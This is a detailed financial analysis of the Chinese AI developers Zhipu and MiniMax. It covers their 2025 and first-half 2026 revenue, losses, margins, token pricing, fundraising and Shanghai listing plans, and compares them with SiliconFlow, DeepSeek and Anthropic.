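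Zhipu had 2,745.0 million yuan in cash, time deposits and short-term investments at the end of 2025, less than its adjusted loss for the year. It had almost twice as much, 5,235.9 million yuan, in undrawn bank credit, which supports the earlier estimate that credit made up more than half of the funds Zhipu counted as available in October. It also owed 727.3 million yuan for computing services, up from 269.5 million a year earlier. The Hong Kong listing raised about 4.5 billion yuan before costs, more than doubling the money Zhipu had without borrowing.

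### MiniMax's 2025 results

MiniMax's revenue rose by 159% in 2025, to $79.0 million, and its gross margin rose from 12.2% to 25.4%. Revenue from the Open Platform and enterprise services grew faster than revenue from the apps, reaching $26.0 million for the year. Its share of total revenue rose from 28.9% in the first nine months to about 41% in the last quarter.

The net loss was $1,871.6 million, or 23.7 times revenue. The adjusted net loss was $250.9 million, or 3.2 times revenue. Almost all of the difference is the $1,589.9 million charge on investors' pre-IPO shares, caused by the rise in the company's valuation.

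| MiniMax ($ million) | Jan–Sep 2025 | Oct–Dec 2025 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 53.4 | 25.6 | 79.0 |
| Charge on investors' pre-IPO shares | 313.5 | 1,276.4 | 1,589.9 |
| Net loss | 512.0 | 1,359.6 | 1,871.6 |
| Adjusted net loss | 186.3 | 64.6 | 250.9 |
| Net loss ÷ revenue | 9.6 | 53.1 | 23.7 |
| Adjusted net loss ÷ revenue | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

MiniMax's revenue grew in the last quarter of 2025, and its adjusted loss was about the same as the average for the three previous quarters. Its net loss, however, was $53 for every dollar of revenue, because of a change in the price that investors were willing to pay for the company just before it listed.

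The claim that both companies lose more than $10 for every $1 of revenue is therefore also false for 2025. MiniMax's net loss was far more than 10 times its revenue, but Zhipu's was 6.5 times, and both companies' adjusted losses were less than 5 times revenue.

#### What happened to the charge after the listings

The charge ended when the companies listed, according to their accounts. MiniMax's preferred shares, recorded as a debt of $3,597.6 million at the end of 2025, automatically became ordinary shares on 9 January 2026. Zhipu's equivalent debt of 10,072.8 million yuan became equity on 8 January. The conversions brought in no cash, but without these debts MiniMax would have ended 2025 with net assets of $949 million instead of net liabilities of $2,648 million, and Zhipu with net assets of 1,962 million yuan instead of net liabilities of 8,111 million.

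Any final charge could cover only the first days of January. MiniMax's would be small if it valued the preferred shares at the offer price of HK$165 when they converted. By a rough count, investors held about 170 million of these shares, which would have been worth around $3.6 billion at that price, almost exactly their recorded value at the end of December.

#### Which loss a report is quoting

Some reports give MiniMax's adjusted loss as its net loss, which makes the net loss look about a seventh of its true size. Others adjust the loss differently from the company. China Daily, for example, gives an adjusted loss of 1.92 billion yuan for 2025, while the company's own figure converts to about 1.71 billion yuan at the same exchange rate. China Daily excluded only the charge on investors' shares, not share-based pay or listing costs.

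The opposite error is to treat the net loss as money spent. *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026), from the financial outlet Leida Finance (雷达财经), says in its headline that MiniMax lost nearly $2.7 billion in four years. That total is correct for net losses, but MiniMax's adjusted losses for 2023 to 2025 were $584 million.

### The plans to list in Shanghai

Within five months of listing in Hong Kong, both companies were preparing to sell shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. This had been Zhipu's original plan, and it had never formally dropped it. Its preparations in Shanghai were still open in January 2026.

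Zhipu's board approved the new plan on 1 June. The company would raise up to 15 billion yuan, about $2.2 billion according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026), from the news site Caijing, gives the planned uses:

- 12 billion yuan to develop general-purpose models
- 2 billion yuan for the platform through which it sells access to them
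- 1 billion yuan for working capital

The sum for models is nearly four times what Zhipu spent on research in 2025. Zhipu said it wanted more ways to raise money for developing and selling its models.

The high share price made this a good time to sell. Zhipu had sold 43.0 million shares in Hong Kong for about 4.5 billion yuan. At its 17 June price of HK$1,660, it could have raised 15 billion yuan by selling about 10 million. On 22 June, shareholders approved an issue of between 2% and 8% of the enlarged company, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *于2026年6月22日举行之年度股东会投票表决结果* (2026). At the Hong Kong price in mid-October, raising 15 billion yuan would have required about 33 million shares, although investors in Shanghai may pay a different price.

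According to 배 (2026), in *[中 하드테크 IPO 빅뱅] ⑧'즈푸AI', 20배 급등 투자스토리 이어갈까*, a Korean market report, investors suspected that the company also hoped to raise its valuation by using both the Hong Kong market, which global investors lead, and Shanghai's, which mainland money dominates.

MiniMax's plan was much less definite. It hired CITIC Securities on 29 May to prepare it for a listing and announced two days later that it was exploring a preliminary proposal, which might not go ahead. It gave no amount, use of funds or timetable. Its shares fell 15.7% on the next trading day and 5.7% the day after. Its need for money was less obvious than Zhipu's, since it had $1,050.3 million in cash and investments at the end of 2025, before it received the Hong Kong proceeds. But its spending was about to rise sharply, and its adjusted loss in the first half of 2026 was larger than in the whole of 2025.

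Chinese regulators also made such listings easier that June. The STAR Market has a listing standard for companies without profits, based on market value and research progress. Until mid-2025, only drug developers had used it. On 17 June the chair of the securities regulator, Wu Qing, said the standard would extend to developers of large AI models. The exchange aimed the change at "high-quality" AI companies that still had little revenue, according to Shen (2026), in *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US*. Zhipu may not need this standard, because another of the market's standards requires annual revenue of only 300 million yuan.

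#### Where the applications stand

Before applying to list in Shanghai, a company must complete "listing guidance", in which a securities firm checks its affairs and trains its managers. Zhipu passed the regulator's check of this work on 17 June. In July it denied press reports that it had withdrawn (可, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*). In mid-September the Shanghai exchange had still not accepted its application for review, according to an account of a meeting with analysts (李, 2026, *智谱分析师交流会*). Zhipu had issued no shares in Shanghai by 30 November, according to its monthly return to the Hong Kong exchange (Z.AI, 2026, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月*).

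Two of Zhipu's steps suggest that its Shanghai application will use accounts up to 30 September 2026. At the September meeting, it said it would not sell shares to new investors between 30 September and the Shanghai listing. In November, its shareholders confirmed its dealings with related parties over the nine months to 30 September, according to Z.AI's *于2026年11月13日举行之临时股东会投票表决结果* (2026). Zhipu has not said that it took either step for this reason, but a prospectus with nine-month accounts would give the first audited figures for its business after the rapid growth of early 2026.

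MiniMax was further behind and still in listing guidance in mid-October. CITIC Securities' second progress report, covering 10 July to 13 October, adds little financial information. It says MiniMax has set up the necessary internal governance but could apply it better. CITIC had also been pressing the company to decide how it would use the money it raised.

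## The first half of 2026 and after: both companies turn to metered model access

Zhipu and MiniMax each had more revenue in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and most of it came from customers who paid to use models over the internet. Zhipu's revenue was 953.9 million yuan, up 399.7% from a year earlier, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Its cloud business supplied 86.5% of that, up from 15.2%. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, up 283.1%. Its Open Platform and enterprise services supplied 63.4% of that, up from 30.3%. Each company's auditor reviewed the half-year figures but did not audit them.

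Losses fell steeply relative to revenue, but both companies' adjusted losses grew in absolute terms. In July, each company raised several times as much money as in its IPO.

### What grew and what shrank

In percentage terms, the revenue mix changed in similar ways at both companies. But MiniMax's app sales doubled even as their share of revenue fell by nearly half, while Zhipu's installation sales shrank.

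| Revenue | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhipu, on-premise (million yuan) | 161.8 | 372.2 | 128.7 |
| Zhipu, cloud (million yuan) | 29.1 | 161.3 | 825.2 |
| MiniMax, apps ($ million) | 21.2 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| MiniMax, Open Platform and enterprise services ($ million) | 9.2 | 16.8 | 73.9 |

Zhipu's installation revenue was 20.5% lower than in the first half of 2025. It fell much more from the second half of 2025, but customers usually accept more installations late in the year. Zhipu says it scaled back this business and became more selective about industries, and that some customers moved to its cloud service. Those customers can explain only a small part of the cloud's growth, since installation revenue fell by 33 million yuan while cloud revenue rose by 796 million.

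The four product categories that Zhipu introduced with its 2025 results show which installations shrank.

| Zhipu's new category | Old category | Revenue, first half of 2025 (million yuan) | Revenue, first half of 2026 (million yuan) | Gross margin, first half of 2025 | Gross margin, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open platform and API | Cloud | 29.1 | 825.2 | −0.4% | 24.6% |
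| Enterprise-level general-purpose large models | On-premise | 147.6 | 67.0 | 58.5% | 42.3% |
| Enterprise-level agents | On-premise | 13.7 | 55.6 | 64.6% | 35.6% |
| Technical services and others | On-premise | 0.5 | 6.1 | 65.8% | 9.4% |

Zhipu counts revenue from the coding agents behind much of its cloud growth under "open platform and API", not "enterprise-level agents". Revenue from enterprise-level agents was four times what it was a year earlier, but only about a third of the 152 million yuan recorded in the second half of 2025. The category's margin also fell sharply, because Zhipu spent heavily on developing and delivering each system.

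### Why customers used so many more tokens

Much of the growth came from models that carry out a task in many steps. A question to a chatbot usually takes one request and one answer, perhaps 1,000 tokens in all. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads the relevant files, changes the code, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again. At each step it sends the model everything that has happened so far.

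Suppose such a task begins with 20,000 tokens of code and each of 30 steps adds 2,000 more. The model then has to process about 1.5 million tokens, or 1,500 times as many as in the chat. (The bill grows less than this, because developers usually charge a lower price for text that the model has already processed.)

Zhipu says coding became its main source of revenue in the first half of 2026. At the end of August its platform had 7.4 million users, 144% more than at the start of the year, and was handling over 40 times as many tokens, so token use per user rose roughly sixteenfold. Daily use by its ten largest customers rose 98-fold, which Zhipu takes as a sign that these customers had moved from trials to regular operation. MiniMax's token use in July was 20 times January's, according to Beijing Business Today's comparison of the two companies' interim reports.

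A given task did not necessarily need more tokens than before. Zhipu cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which its models' cost per task stayed at about $0.20 from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, while their score for overall ability rose from 32 to 60. Zhipu's average price per token rose during 2026, so its newer models probably used fewer tokens on the test tasks. Total use grew because customers gave the models more tasks and longer ones.

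#### Subscriptions for developers

Both companies also sell subscriptions to programmers. Use of Zhipu's GLM Coding Plan rose 23-fold between the start of the year and the end of August. MiniMax credits part of its growth to rapid adoption of its Token Plan.

At Zhipu, subscriptions brought in much less money than metered use. The company books subscription revenue over time, and it booked only 99.6 million yuan that way in the first half. Subscriptions therefore supplied at most 12% of cloud revenue, and customers who paid by use supplied the rest. The same calculation isn't possible for MiniMax because the revenue it books over time includes app memberships.

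Subscriptions may still have mattered more than this suggests, because a programmer who tries a model on a cheap monthly plan can later persuade an employer to buy API access. Neither company says how often this happens.

#### Buyers abroad and at home

The Standard's *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* attributes the growth to demand for cheaper Chinese models as alternatives to American ones. More than half of MiniMax's growth came from outside mainland China, where its revenue rose from $21.9 million to $70.8 million.

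But revenue from China grew faster, from $8.6 million to $45.7 million, so the foreign share fell from 71.8% to 60.8%. A preference for cheap Chinese models over American ones can't explain the growth in China, where MiniMax's main competitors are also Chinese. Zhipu didn't break down its revenue by country in its interim announcement.

Zhang Wenhao, whose company builds AI agents for businesses, told Beijing Business Today that its criteria for choosing a model had changed over the past year. Zhang said companies now also wanted to know whether a model would complete a task accurately, keep costs under control and protect their data. This account comes from one buyer with an interest in the subject, but it fits both developers' figures.

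### Prices rose in 2026

Zhipu raised its prices in 2026, after cutting some by 80% or more during the 2024 price war. By the end of August, its average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year, and its Coding Plan also cost more. MiniMax launched a new model at a much higher price around the start of June, according to a headline in Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026).

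Zhipu presents its price rises as evidence that customers will pay more for a more capable model, but a shortage of computing power explains them at least as well. Demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026), and suppliers can usually raise prices when customers compete for limited capacity. The 101% is also an average, so it would rise if customers switched from cheap models to expensive ones, even if no individual price changed.

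The average may fall again. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash, which it says outperforms GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, wants to cut the running cost of the next version of its M3 model to about a third of M3's at launch, then lower prices to attract more use, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026). Zhipu also faces growing competition from Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

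Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, expects both trends to continue. He predicts in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) that the price of any given level of model ability will keep falling, while developers can charge more for models that can do something new. This is plausible, and if he is right, a developer can keep its prices up only by continually releasing better models.

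#### Usage figures and revenue

If Zhipu sold 40 times as many tokens at twice the price, as its figures suggest, its cloud revenue would be 80 times as high. Cloud revenue averaged 27 million yuan a month in the second half of 2025, so it would have risen to over 2.1 billion a month, more than twice Zhipu's total revenue for the whole first half of 2026.

Timing explains some of the difference, because the usage figure runs to the end of August and the accounts stop in June. Zhipu probably also earned little from much of the additional use. Subscribers pay a fixed fee however many tokens they use within their allowance. In August Zhipu also tested GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously as Ox-Alpha on two outside platforms, where it handled more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Anonymous test models are usually free to use. It isn't clear whether Zhipu counts these tokens in its 40-fold increase.

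### Gross profit grew more slowly than revenue

Growth outweighed thinner margins at both companies, but only just when compared with the previous six months.

| Gross profit | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhipu, cloud (million yuan) | −0.1 | 36 | 202.9 |
| Zhipu, on-premise (million yuan) | 95.5 | 165 | 48.7 |
| **Zhipu, total (million yuan)** | **95.4** | **201** | **251.6** |
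| Zhipu, gross margin | 50.0% | 38% | 26.4% |
| **MiniMax, total ($ million)** | **3.7** | **16.4** | **20.8** |
| MiniMax, gross margin | 12.1% | 34% | 17.9% |

Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue rose by 79% and its gross profit by 25%. MiniMax's revenue rose by 140% and its gross profit by 27%.

Zhipu attributes its lower margin to the growing share of cloud sales, and the figures support this. If each business had kept its margin from the first half of 2025, the shift toward cloud sales alone would have cut the overall margin from 50.0% to about 8%. The cloud business returned to a gross profit, which prevented most of that fall. For 2025 as a whole, the overall margin had fallen mainly because the margin on installations fell.

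Zhipu's cloud margin improved mostly before 2026. It was already about 22% in the second half of 2025 and rose only to 24.6% in the next six months, as revenue grew 5.1-fold and direct costs grew 5.0-fold. Zhipu credits economies of scale, higher prices and cheaper inference for the improvement on a year earlier, but the latest half-year shows little sign of economies of scale.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's statement that its cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year. At its late 2025 margin, Zhipu spent about 78 yuan to earn 100. If the price of every token had doubled and its cost had fallen by 80%, Zhipu would have spent about 16 yuan to earn 200, a margin of 92%. Most of the cost reduction may have come too late to affect the first half. For example, Zhipu did not release GLM-5.3-Flash, which it served entirely on Chinese chips, until August. If the saving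 is real and applies broadly, the accounts for the second half should show a much higher margin, unless Zhipu passes the saving on to its customers.

#### The Open Platform's lost margin

MiniMax says its gross margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026 because its infrastructure became more efficient. But the margin almost halved from the second half of 2025, because direct costs tripled while revenue grew 2.4-fold.

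The company no longer gives a gross margin for each business, but its total gross profit of $20.8 million in the first half of 2026 limits what those margins could have been. The Open Platform and enterprise services had a margin of 69.4% in the first nine months of 2025. At that rate they would have earned $51.3 million of gross profit in the first half of 2026, and the apps would have had to make a gross loss of $30.5 million on sales of $42.6 million. If the apps broke even, the Open Platform's margin was 28%. If they kept their earlier margin of 4.7%, it was 25%.

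The Open Platform's margin therefore almost certainly fell by more than half. Cheap subscriptions, a shift from speech and video towards text, higher prices for rented computing, and a change in how MiniMax divides computing costs between products could each have contributed. MiniMax's best route to profit had been to sell much more through the Open Platform at its old margin. So far it has sold much more, but at a lower margin.

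### Losses of two to three times revenue

| Loss per unit of revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zhipu, net loss (million yuan) | 2,357.9 ÷ 190.9 = **12.4** | 2,072.0 ÷ 953.9 = **2.2** |
| Zhipu, adjusted net loss (million yuan) | 1,752.0 ÷ 190.9 = **9.2** | 1,964.1 ÷ 953.9 = **2.1** |
| MiniMax, net loss ($ million) | 402.2 ÷ 30.4 = **13.2** | 358.0 ÷ 116.6 = **3.1** |
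| MiniMax, adjusted net loss ($ million) | 138.7 ÷ 30.4 = **4.6** | 293.0 ÷ 116.6 = **2.5** |

These are the first figures that cover the same six months of 2025 at both companies. The claim that they lost more than $10 for every $1 of revenue was correct for that half-year if it meant net loss. Nobody could have worked this out from the prospectuses, because MiniMax's covered nine months. By the first half of 2026, the claim was wrong on either measure for both companies.

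Net losses narrowed by 12.1% at Zhipu and 11.0% at MiniMax, entirely because the charge on investors' pre-IPO shares ended when the companies listed. That charge fell from 429.3 million yuan to 22.1 million at Zhipu and from $253.9 million to $31.0 million at MiniMax. Adjusted losses grew by 12.1% at Zhipu and 111.2% at MiniMax.

Investment gains slowed the growth of Zhipu's adjusted loss. Its share of the profits of companies it holds stakes in rose from 14.1 million yuan to 144.2 million, and other investments gained 50.4 million in value. Without these two items, the adjusted loss would have risen by about 22%.

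Research was again the main reason for the losses. Zhipu spent 2,131.2 million yuan on it, 33.6% more than in the first half of 2025. MiniMax spent $296.9 million, an increase of 138.8%, mostly because it rented more computing power for training. Zhipu's research spending rose by 3.4 yuan for every yuan of growth in its gross profit, and MiniMax's rose by $10 for every dollar.

Zhipu paid its entire workforce 482.1 million yuan in the first half of 2026, so at least 77% of its research spending must have gone on things other than staff, mainly computing.

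#### Without research, Zhipu almost breaks even

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu (million yuan) | MiniMax ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross profit | 251.6 | 20.8 |
| Selling and marketing | −177.7 | −27.0 |
| Administration | −103.3 | −30.2 |
| **Result without any research** | **−29.4** | **−36.4** |
| Loss per unit of revenue | 0.03 | 0.31 |

In 2025 neither company could have made a profit by stopping research and selling its existing models. Zhipu could now almost break even that way, because its gross profit rose while it cut marketing and administrative costs. MiniMax also cut its marketing costs, but its administrative costs doubled.

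At its gross margin for the first half of 2026, Zhipu would need about 10 times its revenue to cover all its spending, compared with 21 times in early 2025. MiniMax would need 17 times its revenue, down slightly from 19 times in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's revenue has grown quickly, but so has its research budget, and its gross margin is lower than it was in those nine months.

### Cash spent and money raised

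Neither interim announcement includes a cash-flow statement, but the balance sheets allow an estimate of how much cash each company used.

Zhipu had 2,745.0 million yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments at the start of the year and 4,499.9 million at the end of June. It received roughly 4.4 billion yuan from its listing after costs and borrowed another 1.5 billion from banks, so it must have paid out about 4.2 billion, including almost 0.4 billion for two acquisitions. The remaining 3.8 billion comes to about 630 million a month, or 4.0 times revenue.

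MiniMax's cash and investments rose from $1,050.3 million to $1,322.8 million. It received $679 million from its listing and $98 million in new bank loans, so it used about $505 million. That is 4.3 times its revenue and about $84 million a month, three times the monthly cash use it had assumed in its prospectus eight months earlier.

Both companies used far more cash than their adjusted losses, largely because they paid for computing in advance. Zhipu's prepayments for computing and other services rose from 116.3 million yuan to 1,243.7 million yuan. MiniMax's prepayments and similar assets rose from $17.2 million to $266.2 million. MiniMax also held $74.9 million of equipment by June, after previously owning almost none.

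Operating cash outflow alone was probably between 2.8 and 3.7 times revenue at each company. The range is wide because some of the money went into long-term assets that the announcements don't describe in detail.

Zhipu did not collect its money promptly under metered sales either. Its cloud customers pay in advance or within 60 days of the invoice. By June, Zhipu's customers owed it 844.6 million yuan, up from 339.2 million in December. Most of these bills were less than three months old, as expected when sales are rising quickly. But bills more than six months old, after allowances for bad debts, had grown from 39.9 million yuan to 133.0 million.

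#### The July fundraising

On 13 July Zhipu sold 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each. It raised HK$31.4 billion (about 27.2 billion yuan), six times as much as in its IPO, while increasing its share count by only 4.4%. At the first half's rate of spending, this and the money it already had would last about four years. By mid-October the share price had fallen two thirds below what these investors paid.

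MiniMax raised money on less favourable terms. On 9 July more than 48% of its shares became free to trade for the first time, and the price fell 18% that day, according to a Caixin headline. MiniMax announced its fundraising the next day. It sold 35.6 million shares at HK$268 each and issued HK$6.5 billion of interest-free convertible bonds. The two raised HK$15.9 billion (about $2.0 billion) after costs.

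Bondholders can convert their bonds into shares at HK$335 each. The shares traded at HK$185.10 in mid-October. If the price stays below HK$335, bondholders will want cash when the bonds fall due in 2027, and MiniMax will have to repay about $830 million. The bonds may also make MiniMax's net loss rise or fall with its share price again, and the company already excludes changes in the bonds' value from its adjusted loss.

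MiniMax spent its IPO money much faster than planned. By 21 August it had used 74% of the money it had expected to last until the end of 2030, including all of the part set aside for computing infrastructure, according to its shareholder circular *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). It had also spent HK$1.0 billion of the money it raised in July within about five weeks.

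MiniMax intends to spend 80% of the July money on infrastructure and research by the end of 2027, which it calculates as an additional $92.6 million a month. If that comes on top of the $84 million a month it used in the first half, and higher revenue doesn't offset any of it, its funds at the end of June and the July money would together last about 19 months, or 14 if it has to repay the bonds. It also asked shareholders to vote on 15 September on allowing it to issue up to 69.8 million more shares, although it said it had no definite plan to do so.

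Much of this money will go to Alibaba, which owned 11.4% of MiniMax in August. MiniMax spent $75.6 million on Alibaba's cloud services in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. It proposed raising the limit on such spending from $115 million to $300 million for 2026, and to $500 million for 2028. Alibaba paid MiniMax only $0.5 million for API access in the first half of 2026. MiniMax thus depends on a shareholder that also sells competing models for its computing power.

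### Will the demand last?

Zhipu describes its cloud income as predictable recurring revenue, which it had never had before. Yan said that MiniMax's annualized recurring revenue had passed $800 million in August, and that about 80% of it came from businesses.

An ARR of $800 million means revenue of about $67 million a month. MiniMax's second-quarter revenue was about $75 million, or $25 million a month, based on its 81.8% increase from the first quarter. Monthly revenue must have grown about 2.7-fold between the middle of the second quarter and August. That is faster than the growth between the first two quarters, but the new M3 model and its higher prices make it possible.

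ARR is a less reliable guide to future revenue for metered access than for ordinary software subscriptions, because an API customer can stop sending requests at any time, while a company that buys a year's licence has agreed to pay for the year. Customers' advance payments give some idea of how much revenue is certain. At Zhipu these came to 302.3 million yuan in June, equal to about two months of cloud revenue at the first half's average rate, and some of that came from installation customers.

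The second-half accounts, due by the end of March 2027, will show how far ARR has turned into revenue. If MiniMax's ARR stayed at $800 million from September to December, those four months alone would bring in about $267 million, more than twice its first-half revenue.

Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, doubts that metered access is a new kind of business. Li told Beijing Business Today that both developers had retreated to the cloud infrastructure model. An internet company can serve its ten-millionth user at almost no additional cost, but a model uses computing power and electricity for every token it produces. Li does see advantages in the change, which frees Zhipu from slow, labour-intensive projects and makes MiniMax less dependent on apps whose users cost a lot to serve.

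Zhipu's latest figures support Li's point about costs, since cloud costs rose almost exactly as fast as revenue. Zhipu responds with a measure it calls the compute multiplier, the cloud revenue it earns for each yuan spent on computing for training and inference. It says this rose about 14-fold in a year. But cloud revenue rose 28-fold from a very low base, which implies that Zhipu also roughly doubled its spending on computing. The multiplier would have improved greatly even if Zhipu had become no more efficient at running its models.

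Wang Chao, founder of the Wenyuan think tank, objects on other grounds that API revenue depends almost entirely on how good the model is, which makes the business transparent but fiercely competitive. Zhipu largely agrees that model quality drives revenue. It says each sharp rise in its revenue followed an improvement in its models, and Liu expects competitors to quickly erase any lead on a single ranking. If so, neither company can keep its customers for long without paying to train the next model.

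At the $800 million ARR MiniMax reports for August, half a year would bring in $400 million of revenue and, at the first half's gross margin, about $71 million of gross profit. That would not cover the $354 million MiniMax spent on research, marketing and administration in the first half. Even at the Open Platform's old margin of 69.4%, gross profit would be $278 million.

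## How the figures compare with other AI developers

Zhipu and MiniMax are a small part of China's AI industry, together earning roughly 7% of what Chinese customers spent on large language models in 2024. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a larger net loss per dollar of revenue than either company, but its operations almost broke even.

The market figures are estimates that Zhipu commissioned from Frost & Sullivan, which put Zhipu's share of institutions' spending at 6.6% in 2024. MiniMax earned about 66 million yuan in mainland China that year, or 1.3% of the whole market there. MiniMax put its share of the world market at about 0.3%.

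The five largest suppliers together had only a third of the institutional market. ByteDance and Tencent were not among the five, probably because the estimates count revenue from selling models. A company that gives a model away, or uses it in its own apps, can have a huge number of users and still rank low.

### Developers without public accounts

When the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote about Anthropic's plans in mid-2026, it counted only two stock market listings by AI developers, Zhipu's and MiniMax's. Three of their best-known Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and StepFun, were still private. Press reports on private developers tend to give annualized revenue without a matching loss, so readers can't use them to calculate a loss per yuan of revenue.

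In March 2025, DeepSeek published a calculation of its costs and potential revenue over 24 hours. It said it had used an average of about 1,800 Nvidia H800 chips to answer requests. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips would have cost $87,072. If DeepSeek had charged for every token at the price of its R1 model, its revenue would have been $562,027, giving a gross margin of 85%.

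DeepSeek said its actual revenue was much lower because its website and app were free, its other main model was cheaper and it gave discounts at night. The 85% figure is DeepSeek's own estimate of what it could have earned, and it excludes research and staff costs. It still suggests that a developer can supply tokens cheaply when it keeps its chips in heavy use.

Moonshot releases its models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, so other companies can run the models. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports that the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American hosting companies also sell access to the larger Kimi K3. Moonshot's revenue would therefore understate how widely its models are used.

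### Technology groups with other income

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu can use money from their other businesses, such as online shopping, games and advertising, to pay for AI models. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That averages about 127 billion yuan a year, 40 times Zhipu's research budget for 2025.

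All four also run cloud services, so a customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent servers, storage and databases. Suppose a customer pays 1 yuan for tokens that cost 1.10 yuan to supply. An independent developer loses 0.10 yuan, but a cloud company that makes a 0.30 yuan profit on the same customer's storage still earns 0.20 yuan overall, so it can keep the token price low indefinitely.

Alibaba also earns money from its competitors. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax spent the equivalent of 65% of its revenue on Alibaba's cloud. Similar dependence exists outside China. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it and is one of its largest suppliers of computing, with a contract worth at least $121.3 billion.

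The technology groups' low prices limit what independent developers can charge for a similar model, but that limit can change. Zhipu roughly doubled its average price in 2026, when computing capacity was scarce and its models had improved.

### SiliconFlow: selling tokens without training a leading model

Training new models is the largest cost at both Zhipu and MiniMax. The accounts of a company that sold tokens without this cost would show whether selling tokens is profitable in itself. Beijing SiliconFlow Technology, which applied to list in Hong Kong on 30 June 2026, is close to being such a company. Its listing application describes a "token supply platform" in which the company rents computing power, runs other developers' models on it, most of them free to download, and charges customers for use.

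SiliconFlow had revenue of 55.3 million yuan in 2025 and a gross margin of −24.0%. The newspaper article *硅基流动背负亏损冲刺港股IPO* (经济参考报, 2026) concludes that the company spent 1.24 yuan to supply each yuan's worth of tokens. The real figure is higher, because almost half of the revenue came from installing software on customers' own machines.

| SiliconFlow, 2025 | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin | Direct cost per yuan of revenue |
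|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloud services | 29.3 | −119.0% | 2.19 |
| Installations | 26.1 | 82.5% | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **55.3** | **−24.0%** | **1.24** |

The 2.19 yuan figure excludes the computing that SiliconFlow gave away through free token vouchers. It spent 54.2 million yuan on these vouchers, which it counts as marketing. With them included, it spent about 4 yuan for every yuan of cloud revenue. The 716,012 customers who paid by the token spent an average of 20 yuan each in the year.

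SiliconFlow's adjusted net loss was 187.1 million yuan, or 3.4 times its revenue. That ratio is between MiniMax's 3.2 and Zhipu's 4.4 for the same year, although SiliconFlow does not train a leading model. It still spent 209.2 million yuan on research, partly on share-based pay and partly on making models run well on different chips.

SiliconFlow rented computing before it had enough customers to use it, according to 王 (2026), in *中国最大的独立生态词元供应商硅基流动递表港交所*. Its costs per token should fall as it fills that capacity, and the margin on its cloud services had already improved from −271.6% in 2024. One bad year at a young company doesn't prove that selling tokens must lose money, but PPLabs, which also rents out computing for AI and applied to list in the same month, had similar trouble. Its AI cloud revenue was 119 million yuan in 2025, more than twice SiliconFlow's total, and its gross margin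 there was −10.7%, according to *PPLabs Files For Hong Kong IPO Eyeing Fresh Capital* (2026).

Zhipu's cloud business had a gross margin of 18.9% in 2025, much higher than either. Part of the reason may be that Zhipu sells its own models and can charge more for a new one. SiliconFlow sells models that any other host can offer and has little power over prices. It was the fourth-largest supplier of tokens in China in 2025, with 1.5% of the tokens used. 马 (2026), in *硅基流动冲刺港股*, argues that the three much larger suppliers leave independent platforms very little room.

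### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Anthropic is a good comparison for Zhipu because the two companies sell very similar products. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid by usage and the rest came from subscribers.

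Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for 2025 was almost $42 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it a paper loss on notes that investors could convert into shares. The paper loss, like MiniMax's charge on investors' shares, came from a rise in the company's valuation.

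The table therefore also gives the loss without such charges. For the Chinese companies, this is the net loss excluding the charge on investors' pre-IPO shares. For Anthropic, it is the operating loss. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts that loss at more than $8 billion for 2025. All three figures include share-based pay.

| Loss per unit of revenue | Zhipu | MiniMax | Anthropic |
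|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Net loss, 2025 | 6.5 | 23.7 | about 9 |
| Loss without financing charges, 2025 | 5.2 | 3.6 | over 1.7 |
| Net loss, first half of 2026 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Loss without financing charges, first half of 2026 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.04 |

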